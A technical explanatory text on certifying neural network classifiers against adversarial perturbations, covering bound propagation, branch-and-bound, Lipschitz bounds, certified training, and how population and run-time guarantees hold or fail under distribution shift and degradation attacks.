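Smoothing replaces a network with a vote. Bound propagation certifies the network itself, and its guarantees involve no sampling.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values that each input can take and computes the range for each neuron, layer by layer. Most of the networks studied use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU neurons:

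h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.75

The prediction stays the same as long as the margin, the predicted label's score minus the other label's score, is above zero. Suppose both inputs are 0.5, the margin is 0.25, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1.

Each input then lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest margin consistent with these ranges is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15, which is negative, so the certifier can't certify the prediction.

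The prediction is in fact safe. To reach −0.15, the attacker would need h₁ at its lowest, which requires x₁ = 0.4, and h₂ at its highest, which requires x₁ = 0.6. No single input can do both, but interval bounds include this combination because they are computed for each neuron separately, without tracking the inputs that neurons share. The error tends to grow with every layer.

For larger networks, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each layer's ranges by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds b turns these into

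μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU then applies to both ends of each range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

### Linear relaxations

A tighter method keeps a formula for each neuron instead of just a range. If a ReLU's input is certain to be positive or negative, the formula is exact. For unstable neurons, whose inputs could fall on either side of zero, the certifier bounds the output between two straight lines, a step called linear relaxation.

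In the example, h₁ is stable and equals x₁ + x₂. The neuron h₂ is unstable, with an input between −0.2 and 0.2. A line from zero at the left end to 0.2 at the right end lies on or above the ReLU throughout this range, so

h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1

Substituting this into the margin gives

margin ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals −0.05. The true minimum is 0.05, so this bound has half the error of the interval method's, but it still doesn't prove the prediction safe.

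Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built this into a method called CROWN. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line until only the inputs remain. The worst case then has a simple formula. If the result is a·x + c, its minimum within ε of the original image x₀ is

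a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖

The norm of a depends on the attacker's norm. For an ℓ∞ attacker it is the sum of the absolute values of a, and for an ℓ2 attacker it is the ordinary length. In the example, the formula gives 0.15 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.5) = −0.05, as before. CROWN can use different slopes for the upper and lower lines of each neuron and also handles smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

Better lines tighten the bounds only up to a point. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the tightest bounds possible when the certifier relaxes each layer separately. These were only slightly tighter than the bounds from a method that needs much less computation. The smallest adversarial alterations that PGD found were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. According to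 Li and colleagues, relaxing several neurons together gives tighter bounds but can take exponential time.

### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. It picks an unstable neuron, assumes that its input is positive in one case and negative in the other, and bounds each case separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

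Splitting on h₂ settles the example:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the prediction is robust.

If a case still has a lower bound below zero, the certifier splits another neuron within it. Once it has split every unstable neuron, each case is a linear problem that can be solved exactly, so the method is complete. But 30 unstable neurons can produce up to 2³⁰ cases, about a billion, so the method is practical only if good bounds settle most cases early.

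CROWN on its own makes poor use of the cases, because it can't take account of a condition such as x₁ ≥ x₂ when it bounds the rest of the network. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this by adding a penalty term. In the case where a neuron's input z is at least zero, it subtracts βz from the margin, for some β ≥ 0. For inputs that belong to the case, the new expression is never larger than the margin, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the margin. For inputs that don't belong, z is negative and the term raises the expression, which stops them from lowering the bound. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so an operator can stop the search for a good value early and keep the best bound found so far.

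Exact methods can find adversarial examples that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight for which PGD found no adversarial example after 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a two.

### Why complete certification is NP-complete

Complete certifiers probably cannot avoid exponential growth in the worst case, because deciding whether any input in a given region makes a network produce a given kind of output is NP-complete. A proposed input is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

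The proof of hardness builds logic puzzles out of neurons. In the puzzle known as 3SAT, the task is to make a list of clauses true, where each clause requires at least one of three statements to hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

The value computed for each clause is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The network adds these values, so its output reaches the number of clauses only if every clause is true. Further neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A program that could always tell whether the network can reach that output could therefore solve any 3SAT problem.

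*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is still hard for networks with a single hidden layer. It also showed that the difficulty comes from determining which side of zero each ReLU's input is on. Once that is specified, the rest is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. If the number of ReLUs is fixed, the problem is tractable however many inputs the network has.

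Approximating the robust radius is also hard in general. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time certifier is guaranteed to find even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius for every network. Certifiers can still do well on particular networks, which is one reason to train networks that are easy to certify.

### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by any distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. If the function maps an input to a network's list of scores, and both distances are measured in ℓ2, then altering the input by δ moves the list by at most L‖δ‖.

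To change the prediction, the attacker has to close the gap between the top score and another score. The most efficient way is to lower the top score and raise the other by the same amount, t. This moves the list by √(t² + t²) = √2·t and closes the gap by 2t. A movement of L‖δ‖ can therefore close the gap by at most √2·L‖δ‖, so the prediction can't change within

R = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

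If the top two scores are 3.1 and 1.7 and L is 1, the certified radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. If L is 10, it is about 0.099. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for ℓp norms, in which 2^(1/q) replaces √2 and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also covers the general case.

The constant L doesn't depend on the input, so the developer computes it once, after training. From then on, certifying an image takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division.

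Computing L exactly is hard, but multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound. ReLU has a constant of 1. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, which is the most it can stretch any input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) estimates this norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose to find the direction that the matrix stretches most.

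The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same direction as much as possible. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4 and the certified radius is a quarter of what it could be. In an ordinary network with dozens of layers, the radius can become too small to be useful.

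The bound is also loose because L reflects the steepest slope anywhere, including regions that contain no realistic images. A local constant, which covers only the ball around one image, is never larger, but the certifier must compute it again for each image. Global constants are less limiting than they seem. Leino and colleagues proved that if a model can certify some finite set of points using local constants, there is another model that makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them all using one global constant. The proof doesn't show that training will find that model.

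Most recent work builds networks entirely from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the bound for the whole network is also 1. Orthogonal matrices meet this requirement because they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines them with operations that shift parts of the image sideways to train ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters. Standard attention layers, which most language models use, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so developers can't certify an ordinary language model by multiplying layer constants.

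Randomised smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. For any base classifier f, applying Φ⁻¹ to the probability that the smoothed classifier g assigns a label gives a value that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The top label's value can fall at this rate while the runner-up's rises equally fast, so the gap between them closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the smoothing formula for the certified radius. The noise guarantees a small Lipschitz constant for g however steep f is, so f can be almost any network.

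### Training a model for its certifier

Most certifiers give poor results on a model that wasn't trained for certification, because it may have many unstable neurons, layers with large Lipschitz constants, or unreliable predictions under noise. Adversarial training doesn't reliably fix this. Li and colleagues report that complete certifiers can show that small models with strong empirical defences are highly robust, but that most incomplete certifiers can't.

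Certified training puts the certifier's own bound into the training objective. Gowal and colleagues compute a pessimistic set of scores for each training image, with the correct label at its lower bound and every other label at its upper bound. They then minimise

κ × (error on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (error on the pessimistic scores)

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is equivalent to ordinary training. The developers then gradually lower κ, typically to 0.5, and raise ε to its target. Training tends to be unstable without this gradual change.

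Unlike adversarial training, certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case error. This pushes the network towards weights that make the bound tight, even if the bound is loose for networks in general.

In the two-neuron example, the interval bound on the margin was −0.15, mostly because of the unstable neuron h₂. If training reduced the weight on h₂ from 1 to 0.2, the bound would rise to 0.01, which is enough to certify the prediction. But the network would then lose most of the information in h₂, which might be useful for other images. Cohen and colleagues cite a similar effect in networks trained with an earlier certified method, where many weights had shrunk to exactly zero.

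For Lipschitz networks, Leino and colleagues add an extra label, ⊥, meaning "not certified". To score ⊥, they take each rival label's score, add the most that an alteration within the budget could narrow its gap to the top label given the two labels' Lipschitz constants, and use the highest total. If ⊥ scores highest, the model abstains. During training ⊥ is never the correct answer, so the ordinary training objective rewards predictions that are both correct and certified. Mangal and colleagues, including Leino, consider Lipschitz-based training the most promising route to models that are accurate and robust and take little compute to certify.

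A network trained for one certifier is often hard to certify with another, so a developer usually has to choose the certifier, the norm and a rough perturbation budget before training begins. Denoised smoothing is the main exception because it works with an existing classifier. According to *Position*, Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they support fewer network designs and often give smaller certified radii.

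In the table, "deterministic" means that the proof has no chance of error from sampling, although the program that computes it may still make rounding errors.

| Method | Guarantee | Norm covered | Models supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise | Probabilistic | ℓ2; others only weakly, by conversion | Any classifier that is accurate on noisy inputs |
| Denoised smoothing | Probabilistic | ℓ2, as above | Existing classifiers, including ones available only by query |
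| Interval bounds | Deterministic, incomplete | Mainly ℓ∞ | Networks trained to have tight interval bounds |
| Linear relaxations | Deterministic, incomplete | Any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 | Mostly small and medium-sized networks with ReLU or similar functions |
| Branch-and-bound | Deterministic, complete if it has time to finish | Mainly ℓ∞ | Small ReLU networks |
| Lipschitz bounds | Deterministic, incomplete | Mainly ℓ2 | Networks built from layers with known constants, which excludes standard attention |

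## Guarantees computed before deployment for a population of inputs

A developer who runs a certifier on labelled test images gets a percentage called the certified accuracy. Under certain assumptions, this is a lower bound on the model's average accuracy in use under any attack within the budget. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, call this a distributional guarantee because it describes an average over the images the model is likely to receive.

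### Why certified accuracy limits what attackers can do

Mangal and colleagues give the exact result as Theorem 5.3 of their paper. Let D be the distribution of unaltered inputs, F the model and F* the function that gives each input its true label. Let C(x) = 1 if the certifier proves that F's prediction is constant within ε of x. For an input x from D,

certified accuracy = P( F(x) = F*(x) and C(x) = 1 )

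The attacker sees x and adds an alteration δ of size at most ε. The theorem states that, for every such attacker,

P( F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ) ) ≥ certified accuracy

The left-hand side is the model's accuracy on the attacked inputs. The proof has three steps:

1. Assume that no alteration within the budget changes the true label, so that F*(x + δ) = F*(x). Accuracy on the attacked inputs is then P( F(x + δ) = F*(x) ).
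2. Replace the attacker's δ with the most harmful alteration for each x. Accuracy either falls or stays the same.
3. Consider the inputs that F classifies correctly and that have a certificate. The certifier is sound, so even the most harmful alteration leaves these predictions correct. Accuracy is therefore at least the share of such inputs, which is the certified accuracy.

Mangal and colleagues state the theorem with a strict inequality, but their proof supports only "at least". The strict inequality fails when a model classifies every input correctly and has a certificate for each, because both sides then equal 100%.

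The same argument works for alterations other than ℓp changes if the certifier covers them. For example, Fischer and colleagues guaranteed 73% accuracy under rotations of up to 30 degrees on a reduced version of ImageNet. Rotating a digital image also blurs it slightly. They estimated a limit on this error from training images, so their guarantee also relies on a second sample.

### From the test images to the population

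The theorem is about certified accuracy over the whole distribution, whereas a developer measures it on a sample. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality to connect the two. If the developer tests n independent images, then with confidence 1 − α,

population certified accuracy ≥ measured certified accuracy − √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. A measured 60% then supports at least 58.8% with 10,000 test images, but only 54.5% with 500.

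Tests of randomised smoothing on ImageNet commonly use about 500 images because certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their 500 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which by Hoeffding's inequality supports a population figure of at least 43.5%. This inequality gives a conservative bound, and an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes would raise the 54.5% to about 56%.

The calculation also assumes that the developer chose the model before looking at the test results. Someone who tests ten models and reports the best one has ten chances of a lucky score. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the ten corrects for this:

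| Test images | Lower bound for one model that scores 60% | Lower bound for the best of ten, at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58.8% | 58.4% |
| 500 | 54.5% | 52.7% |

### What the deployed system has to run

A population guarantee needs no check at run time, so the developer can spend minutes certifying each test image and then deploy the model without the certifier. But the guarantee doesn't show which predictions are safe. If the bound is 60% and 1,000 attacked images arrive, the operator can expect at least 600 correct answers on average, and would need a certificate for each incoming image to tell which ones they are.

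Randomised smoothing still requires sampling after deployment, because its certified accuracy applies to the vote over noisy copies of an input, not to the base classifier. Prediction can use far fewer copies than certification. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 copies, but only 0.15 seconds to predict a label with 100. Prediction abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

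An attacker can make these abstentions more common. In the earlier panda example, an alteration inside the certified radius could cut the "panda" share to 63%. With 100 copies and a permitted error rate of 0.1%, the system needs about 67 votes for one label to answer, so it would abstain roughly three times in four. With 1,000 copies, it would almost always answer.

The theorem counts only correct answers, so a system that uses too few copies can fall below its certified accuracy even if it returns no wrong labels. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning label keeps a clear lead. The developer could then use enough copies to detect that lead.

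### The same test set under attack

Leino and colleagues report both empirical and certified accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. The network classified 77.0% of unaltered test images correctly and 69.2% after a PGD attack, while its certified accuracy was 58.4%.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to either of the last two figures. With 10,000 test images, the developer subtracts 1.2 points and gets 68.0% for the PGD attack and 57.2% for the certificates. The 68.0% applies to new images attacked with the same version of PGD, while the 57.2% applies to new images under any attack within the budget.

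### When an alteration changes the true label

The first step of the proof fails if an alteration within the budget changes what the image shows. Mangal and colleagues therefore assume that the true label is constant within ε of every input in the distribution. They also assume that inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, but this follows from the first assumption, because the point halfway between two closer inputs would be within ε of both and would have both labels.

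Standard datasets pass the separation test. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. Excluding a few very noisy examples, the smallest distances were three to seven times the usual perturbation budgets.

However, separation within a dataset is weak evidence for the assumption, because the dataset contains only some of the images that people can label. An altered "3" may look like a "5" even if the dataset contains no similar image.

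In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such images around MNIST digits. For each digit, their program found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

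At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, people gave a new label to 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The researchers tested these images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at the same budget. Its predictions matched the original labels for 96% of the program's images but matched people's labels for only 63%. On the handmade images, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time.

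The certificates were all valid, since the network's predictions stayed constant, but the correct answers had changed. If the attacker can change the true label of a share q of inputs, the theorem guarantees only the certified accuracy minus q. Here that is 87% minus 88%, which is negative, so no guarantee remains.

A budget of 0.4 is unusually large, as it lets the attacker turn black pixels almost mid-grey. The assumption that changes within the budget leave the correct label unchanged is more plausible at the budgets common for colour photographs, but it can still fail. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Even at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues found that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their labels. The ℓ2 radii certified on ImageNet look safer. Cohen and colleagues certified radii of up to about 3, whereas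 replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19 in one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples.

### Attackers who choose the input or exceed the budget

The theorem gives no bound for changes larger than ε, so a developer who is unsure of the attacker's limits has to certify accuracy at several values of ε.

An attacker can also defeat the guarantee without exceeding the budget. The theorem covers attackers who alter inputs drawn from D, such as photographs taken by ordinary users. An attacker who can submit any photograph may instead search for one that the model gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. Accuracy on those submissions could be zero even if certified accuracy is 90%, because certified accuracy is an average over D and the attacker's submissions are not drawn from D.

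### When deployment inputs differ from the test set

The distribution can also change without an attacker, such as when the weather changes or the operator installs a new camera. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) stress that certified accuracy is informative only if the test and deployment data have the same distribution. They also show that an attacker can deliberately cause a shift with a backdoor planted during training.

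In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured how natural changes to images affect randomised smoothing. They certified models on ordinary test images and on copies with 15 kinds of corruption, then compared the average certified ℓ2 radius, counting wrong predictions as zero.

| Test images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
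| Uncorrupted | 0.600 | 0.461 |
| Random noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.385 | 0.435 |
| Blur and elastic distortion | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| Fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast | 0.155 | 0.301 |
| Average over all corruptions | 0.256 | 0.363 |

On ImageNet, the average certified radius was 57% smaller on corrupted images than on uncorrupted ones, and about three-quarters smaller for weather and lighting corruptions. Sun and colleagues attribute this pattern to training with Gaussian noise, which prepares a model for fine-grained changes but not for broad ones such as fog. Training on more varied alterations raised the average radius on corrupted images from 0.256 to 0.397, still well below the same model's average of 0.750 on uncorrupted images.

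Each certificate for a foggy image is as valid as any other, but a developer would be wrong to use an average from clear images to predict how a model will perform in fog.

A shift can also leave predictions stable but wrong. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) tested smoothing on coloured MNIST digits, where colour is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data. Both accuracy and the average certified radius dropped sharply because the classifier had learned to rely on colour.

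Correcting for a shift requires knowing what has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies a related guarantee for systems that answer only when they are likely to be right, in a setting without attackers. When 30% of requests fell outside the system's scope, an outdated rule for when to answer was right only 75.3% of the time. Reweighting the data to match the new mix of requests raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

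Reweighting can't help if the inputs look the same but their correct labels have changed. Monitoring is also slow to detect such a change. With a shift of 2.5%, it detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

### Bounds that allow for a shift

A developer can make the guarantee cover some change in the distribution of inputs. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) measure this change by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other, with each input keeping its label as it moves.

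Their model adds random noise to each input and classifies the result once, without a vote. If two inputs are close together, their clouds of noisy copies overlap heavily, so the model's chance of being right is similar for both. With Gaussian noise, the two chances differ by at most

ψ(d) = erf( d / (2√2·σ) )

where d is the ℓ2 distance between the inputs and erf is the error function from statistics. The curve of ψ flattens as d grows, so for a given average distance, the average loss of accuracy is greatest when every input moves equally far. A shift with Wasserstein distance ε can therefore reduce accuracy by at most ψ(ε).

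Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy model is 80% accurate on the original distribution. An average shift of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 8 points, to 72%, and an average shift of 0.5 can lower it by at most 38 points, to 42%.

This bound also covers an attacker whose perturbations are limited in average size rather than individually. Such an attacker can leave the most robust images alone and perturb the vulnerable ones more, which the ordinary theorem doesn't allow. The method also takes little compute. Kumar and colleagues computed a bound for the whole distribution in about 25 seconds from 100,000 samples, and the deployed model runs once per input. However, the bound covers only average accuracy and doesn't guarantee that any single prediction is stable.

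Kumar and colleagues also use a measure of distance other than pixel distance to bound accuracy when the strengths of the red, green and blue channels change. In one version, the model classifies each image from a single colour channel chosen at random, and its guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1% however large the colour shift. The researchers had no suitable measure of distance for more complicated changes such as weather, the kind that did the most harm in Sun and colleagues' tests.

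To use a bound like this, the developer must know how far the inputs will move and assume that the correct label for a given input stays the same. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a similar bound from limits on how fast a model's error can change. It explains that, without the second assumption, the bound must include an extra term that nobody can estimate from unlabelled deployment data.

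### Properties over the whole input space

A guarantee that held for every possible input wouldn't depend on the input distribution. Local robustness can't hold everywhere, because any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary between them, and inputs on either side can be arbitrarily close. To avoid this problem, Leino and colleagues let the model abstain near the boundary. They call a model globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label, unless the model abstains on at least one of them.

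A network with a "not certified" label never assigns different classes to two inputs within ε of each other if it abstains wherever the Lipschitz bound can't certify a radius of ε/2. If two such inputs did get different classes, the point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of both, so the underlying network would have to give it both classes, which is impossible. Regions with different classes are therefore separated by a band at least ε wide in which the model abstains.

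Global robustness holds under any shift in the inputs, but even a useless model that always abstains has this property. The developer still needs labelled test data to measure how often the model answers and how often it is right, and both rates can get worse after a shift. The system also has to run the abstention check on every input.

Proving a global property of an ordinary network after training is much harder. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) checks whether any two nearby inputs in a box can produce outputs that differ by more than a set amount. The verifier must analyse two runs of the network at once, with neither input fixed. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses a version of this property that applies only where the network is confident. Earlier verifiers for that version could handle at most tens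 of neurons, compared with thousands for local robustness.

Most possible images look like random static, so a network can fail a global robustness test because of inputs it will never receive. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead use a program to generate meaningful inputs at random, then estimate robustness over those inputs with a stated level of statistical confidence. This makes larger networks easier to assess, but the result is still a population guarantee, and it applies to deployment only if the program generates inputs like those the system will receive.

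## Guarantees computed at run time for a single input

An operator can find out which individual predictions are safe by running the certifier on each input as it arrives. The system returns a prediction when the proof succeeds and abstains when it fails.

### The abstaining classifier

Mangal and colleagues write such a system as a new classifier F⊥, built from the model F and a certifier for the budget ε:

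F⊥(z) = F(z) if the certifier approves z at radius ε, and ⊥ otherwise

Here z is the input the system receives, which an attacker may have altered, and ⊥ means the system abstains. The certifier must finish before the answer is due, which rules out the slower methods for many uses.

Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into two groups. Some, such as a simpler and more robust model or a set of handwritten rules, always produce an answer, but usually a worse one. Others maintain the quality of the answers but cause delays or refusals. For example, a login system can deny access, a self-driving car can stop or hand control to the driver, and an app store can send a program to a human reviewer.

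For a fallback that always answers, the accuracy of the whole system is

(1 − a) × (accuracy when the model answers) + a × (accuracy of the fallback)

where a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time when it answers and the fallback is right 70% of the time. If a is 20%, the system is right 90% of the time. If a rises to 80%, accuracy falls to 75%, even though every certificate is still valid.

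### Why a certificate rules out a changed prediction

The operator sees only z, and doesn't know the original input x or whether anyone has altered it. Theorem 5.4 of Mangal and colleagues' paper shows that a certificate for z is enough. Suppose the attacker kept to the budget, so that ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε. Then

if F⊥(z) ≠ ⊥, then F(z) = F(x)

The proof has three steps:

1. The system answered, so the certifier approved z. The certifier is sound, so F gives the same label to every input within ε of z.
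2. Distance is the same in both directions. Since z is within ε of x, x is within ε of z.
3. The certificate therefore covers x, and F(x) = F(z).

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) had already proved this for its own certifier, which uses linear relaxations. Wong and Kolter present the certifier as a detector that flags every adversarial example within the budget but also some harmless inputs.

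This theorem rests on fewer assumptions than the population guarantee. It doesn't depend on a distribution of inputs or a labelled test set, and it holds even if the alteration changes what the image shows. A new camera or a change in the weather may make the system abstain more often, but it can't make a sound certifier issue a false certificate. Lorenz and colleagues see this as the main reason to certify at run time.

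PGD can't replace the certifier here, because it could search the ball around z and still miss an original x with a different label.

With randomised smoothing, each certificate has a small chance of error, and these chances add up over many inputs. If the chance is 0.1% per input, a system that processes a million inputs may issue up to about 1,000 false certificates on average. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which applies smoothing to the protection of private data, explains that an input without a certificate at the chosen confidence must count as an abstention, because treating it otherwise would overstate the guarantee. Repeating the sampling until a certificate appears weakens the guarantee, since ten attempts at 0.1% allow an error rate of up to about 1%.

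### The same label, which may be wrong

The theorem guarantees only that the model's two predictions match, not that they are correct. If F labels an unaltered photograph of a panda "gibbon", a certificate for the altered photograph guarantees only that F labels both "gibbon". Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true label at run time, and that no existing method comes close to this.

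An attacker may have changed every pixel of a certified input by the full budget without affecting the prediction. Lorenz and colleagues therefore claim too much when they describe run-time certification as a guarantee that no attacker manipulated the input.

One of their own experiments shows that a network's predictions can be stable but mostly wrong. They added randomly labelled digits with a small white square in the corner to the MNIST training data. Networks trained for certification on this data correctly classified an average of only 8.8% of test digits with the square. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the certifier still approved 93.6% of the predictions on such digits.

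On ordinary data, certified predictions tend to be right more often than uncertified ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, found that correctly classified inputs usually had much larger certified radii than misclassified ones. They proposed rejecting any input whose radius fell below a threshold. For an MNIST network with 98.6% accuracy, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of the misclassified digits and only 3% of the correctly classified ones. At those rates, the error rate would fall from 1.4% on all digits to about 0.4% on accepted ones.

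The filter also rejected all the adversarial examples from two attacks that look for the smallest change that alters the label. Those attacks stop just past the boundary between two labels, where the radius is necessarily tiny. An attacker who knew about the filter could push the image further past the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network, the radii of images altered by the fast gradient sign method were almost indistinguishable from those of correctly classified images. The link between a large radius and a correct label is therefore only empirical, and an attacker can break it.

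### Why an answer under attack needs twice the margin

An attacker who can't change a prediction may still be able to make the system abstain. Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that F labels differently. If r(x) > ε, no alteration within the budget changes the label. But the certifier checks z, and can approve it only if r(z) > ε.

Moving an input by some distance brings it closer to the boundary by at most that distance, so

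r(z) ≥ r(x) − ε

The attacker reaches this minimum by moving straight towards the nearest point on the boundary. The check is therefore certain to pass only if r(x) − ε > ε, that is, if r(x) > 2ε.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and a correctly classified image lies 0.7 from the boundary. The attacker can't push the image across the boundary, but can move it to a point 0.2 from the boundary, where the certifier can't prove robustness at 0.5. The system then abstains, although F still gives the right label. An image that started 1.1 from the boundary would still be 0.6 from it after the same attack, and the system would answer.

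A more precise certifier wouldn't help, because an input with another label does lie 0.2 from z. The system can't tell which side of the boundary the original input was on. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* that any defence that checks local robustness is inherently over-cautious, even with a complete certifier, and they show that attackers can exploit this.

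The table shows what an attacker with budget ε can do to an input that F classifies correctly, if the certifier is complete.

| Distance from the unaltered input to the boundary | Model without the check | Model with the check |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2ε | Correct | Correct |
| Between ε and 2ε | Correct | Correct, unless the attacker makes it abstain |
| Less than ε | Attacker can cause a wrong label | Correct or abstains, but never wrong |

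Certified accuracy at ε therefore overstates how often the deployed system will answer under attack. Developers measure it on unaltered test images, so it gives the share of unaltered inputs that the system will answer correctly. Under attack, the share that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly is the certified accuracy at 2ε.

The difference can be large. For an MNIST network with ordinary training, Lorenz and colleagues certified 87.5% of predictions at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, but only 18.9% at 0.04. At a budget of 0.02, a system using this network would answer on 87.5% of unaltered digits, but the certificates at 0.04 would guarantee an answer under attack on only 18.9%. With certified training, 95.7% of predictions were certified at 0.04, so training for twice the budget may lose little on an easy task like this one.

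If z is within ε of x, a certificate at radius 2ε for x proves that F is constant within ε of z, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. An incomplete certifier run on z may still fail to prove this. That can't happen with a global Lipschitz bound. Moving the input by ε can reduce the gap between the top two scores only by a fixed amount, so the certified radius falls by at most ε. Some linear relaxations use different lines for each input and don't have this property.

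### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Allowing a system to abstain makes robustness easier because the system only has to notice that something is wrong. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that, with unlimited computing time, this advantage is a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

Tramèr calls a detector robust on an input x if it classifies x correctly and, for every alteration within the budget, either gives the correct label or rejects the altered input. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

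A classifier that is robust within ε can be turned into a detector that is robust within 2ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within ε of it. It can't accept an altered input z with a wrong label if z is at most 2ε from the original input x, because the point halfway between x and z would then need two different labels, as with global robustness.

This detector is the abstaining classifier with a complete certifier. The same check at radius ε therefore supports two guarantees:

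- If the alteration is at most ε, any answer matches the prediction for the original input.
- If the alteration is at most 2ε, any answer matches the prediction for the original input, provided that the original would also have passed the check.

The operator can't verify the condition in the second guarantee at run time because the original input isn't available. The developer can use test images to estimate how often the condition holds, which gives a population guarantee. Only the guarantee at ε applies to each answer individually.

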